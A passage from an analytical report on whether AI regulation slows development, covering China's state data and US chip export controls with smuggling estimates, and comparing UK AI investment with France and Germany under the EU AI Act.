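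The result is convincing for facial recognition, since the companies could use the same data and trained algorithms for both kinds of product. It applies much less to chatbots, because developers train language models mostly on online text, and police video is of little help in teaching a model to write code or summarise a contract. State data may have helped make China a leader in facial recognition, but it probably contributed little to DeepSeek's R1.

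The reply also weakens the case for blaming Europe's rules. If state support can hide how much regulation slows AI development in China, then a lack of capital can exaggerate the effect of regulation in Europe. Overall performance therefore doesn't show how much the rules slow development in either place. China's record does disprove the simplest version of the claim, that a country with strict AI rules cannot stay near the frontier.

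### American chip controls

US export controls limit China's AI capability more clearly than any other rule. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China on national security grounds. These controls deny developers hardware, whereas most ethics and safety rules impose conditions on how developers work.

China cannot easily replace the missing chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

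Smuggling is good evidence that the controls hurt, because companies would have little reason to buy from smugglers if they could get enough chips legally. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's total computing power, though the range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records offer some support. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

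If the central estimate is right, the share of computing power that the controls have pushed into the black market is more than twice the share that Demirer and colleagues estimate EU firms gave up under the GDPR. The comparison is rough, and it leaves out the chips that Chinese companies wanted but never obtained.

Nobody knows how much computing power China would have without the controls. Its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they could not have matched American spending on chips anyway. The controls may have caused some of that revenue gap, since a company with too few chips cannot serve as many customers.

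The effect on models has so far been much smaller than the effect on chips. More than three years after the controls began, the best Chinese model was only slightly behind on Arena, although China had about a seventh of America's computing power. Chinese developers may have made up the difference with more efficient methods, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, which customs records attribute to other countries. The controls may also take longer to have their full effect, because the chips companies already owned become less useful as models grow. Even a rule that severely restricts an input can therefore have a modest effect on a country's best models, at least for a few years.

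### The United Kingdom outside the AI Act

The United Kingdom is a closer comparison for the EU because it kept the GDPR but has no equivalent of the AI Act. It has mostly left AI to existing regulators. If the AI Act were a major cause of Europe's weakness, the United Kingdom should have gained on the United States since 2021, or at least lost less ground than France and Germany.

British AI companies raised $34.1 billion between 2013 and 2025, compared with $32.7 billion for French and German companies together, according to Stanford HAI. These totals fit fairly well with foreign media reports, cited by 何, that the UK's AI industry is worth more than those of France and Germany combined. The reports also say the UK's industry is growing twice as fast, but that does not fit Stanford HAI's figures for 2025, when British companies raised $5.9 billion and French and German companies together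 raised $8.3 billion.

The table sets each country against the United States. Its figures for 2013–2024 come from subtracting the 2025 numbers from Stanford HAI's running totals.

| | Private AI investment, 2013–2024, share of US | Private AI investment, 2025, share of US | Newly funded AI companies, 2013–2024, share of US | Newly funded AI companies, 2025, share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 25% | 4.3% | 23% | 8.2% |
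| United Kingdom | 6.0% | 2.1% | 13% | 8.8% |
| France | 2.4% | 1.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Germany | 2.8% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 4.7% |

Britain fell further behind the United States, and its share of investment shrank proportionally more than France's or Germany's. The number of newly funded AI companies is a steadier measure, since one huge deal can't distort it. Britain had 51% of those companies in the three European countries in 2013–2024 and 49% in 2025. If the AI Act had driven founders or investors out of France and Germany, Britain's share should have risen.

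This test could understate any effect of the AI Act. The earlier period includes more than three years after the Commission proposed the Act, so part of any effect would already be in the baseline. British companies that sell to the EU must also follow the Act, which narrows the difference between the two groups.

The choice of database also matters. The OECD total for venture capital in British AI companies in 2025 is more than twice Stanford HAI's figure for all private investment, which makes Britain look much closer to the United States. But three deals made up about half of the OECD total, so how well Britain did in 2025 depends largely on whether those deals count as investment in British AI.

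Other measures don't show a clear advantage for Britain either. The share of people who use AI is higher in Britain than in Germany but lower than in France. Britain and France each produced one notable model in 2025. British AI patents grew more slowly than the EU's around the time the AI Act was proposed, but American developers delayed or withheld fewer models in the UK than in the EU. Differences in regulation plausibly explain only this last advantage.

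Britain's larger AI industry has other likely causes. British venture funds invested $20.7 billion in AI companies worldwide in 2025, while funds in the whole EU invested $14.5 billion. The British government also awarded $1.6 billion in AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, compared with $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. Those contracts are small compared with private investment, but they give young companies a first customer. Britain may still benefit from its lighter rules once the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply in December 2027.
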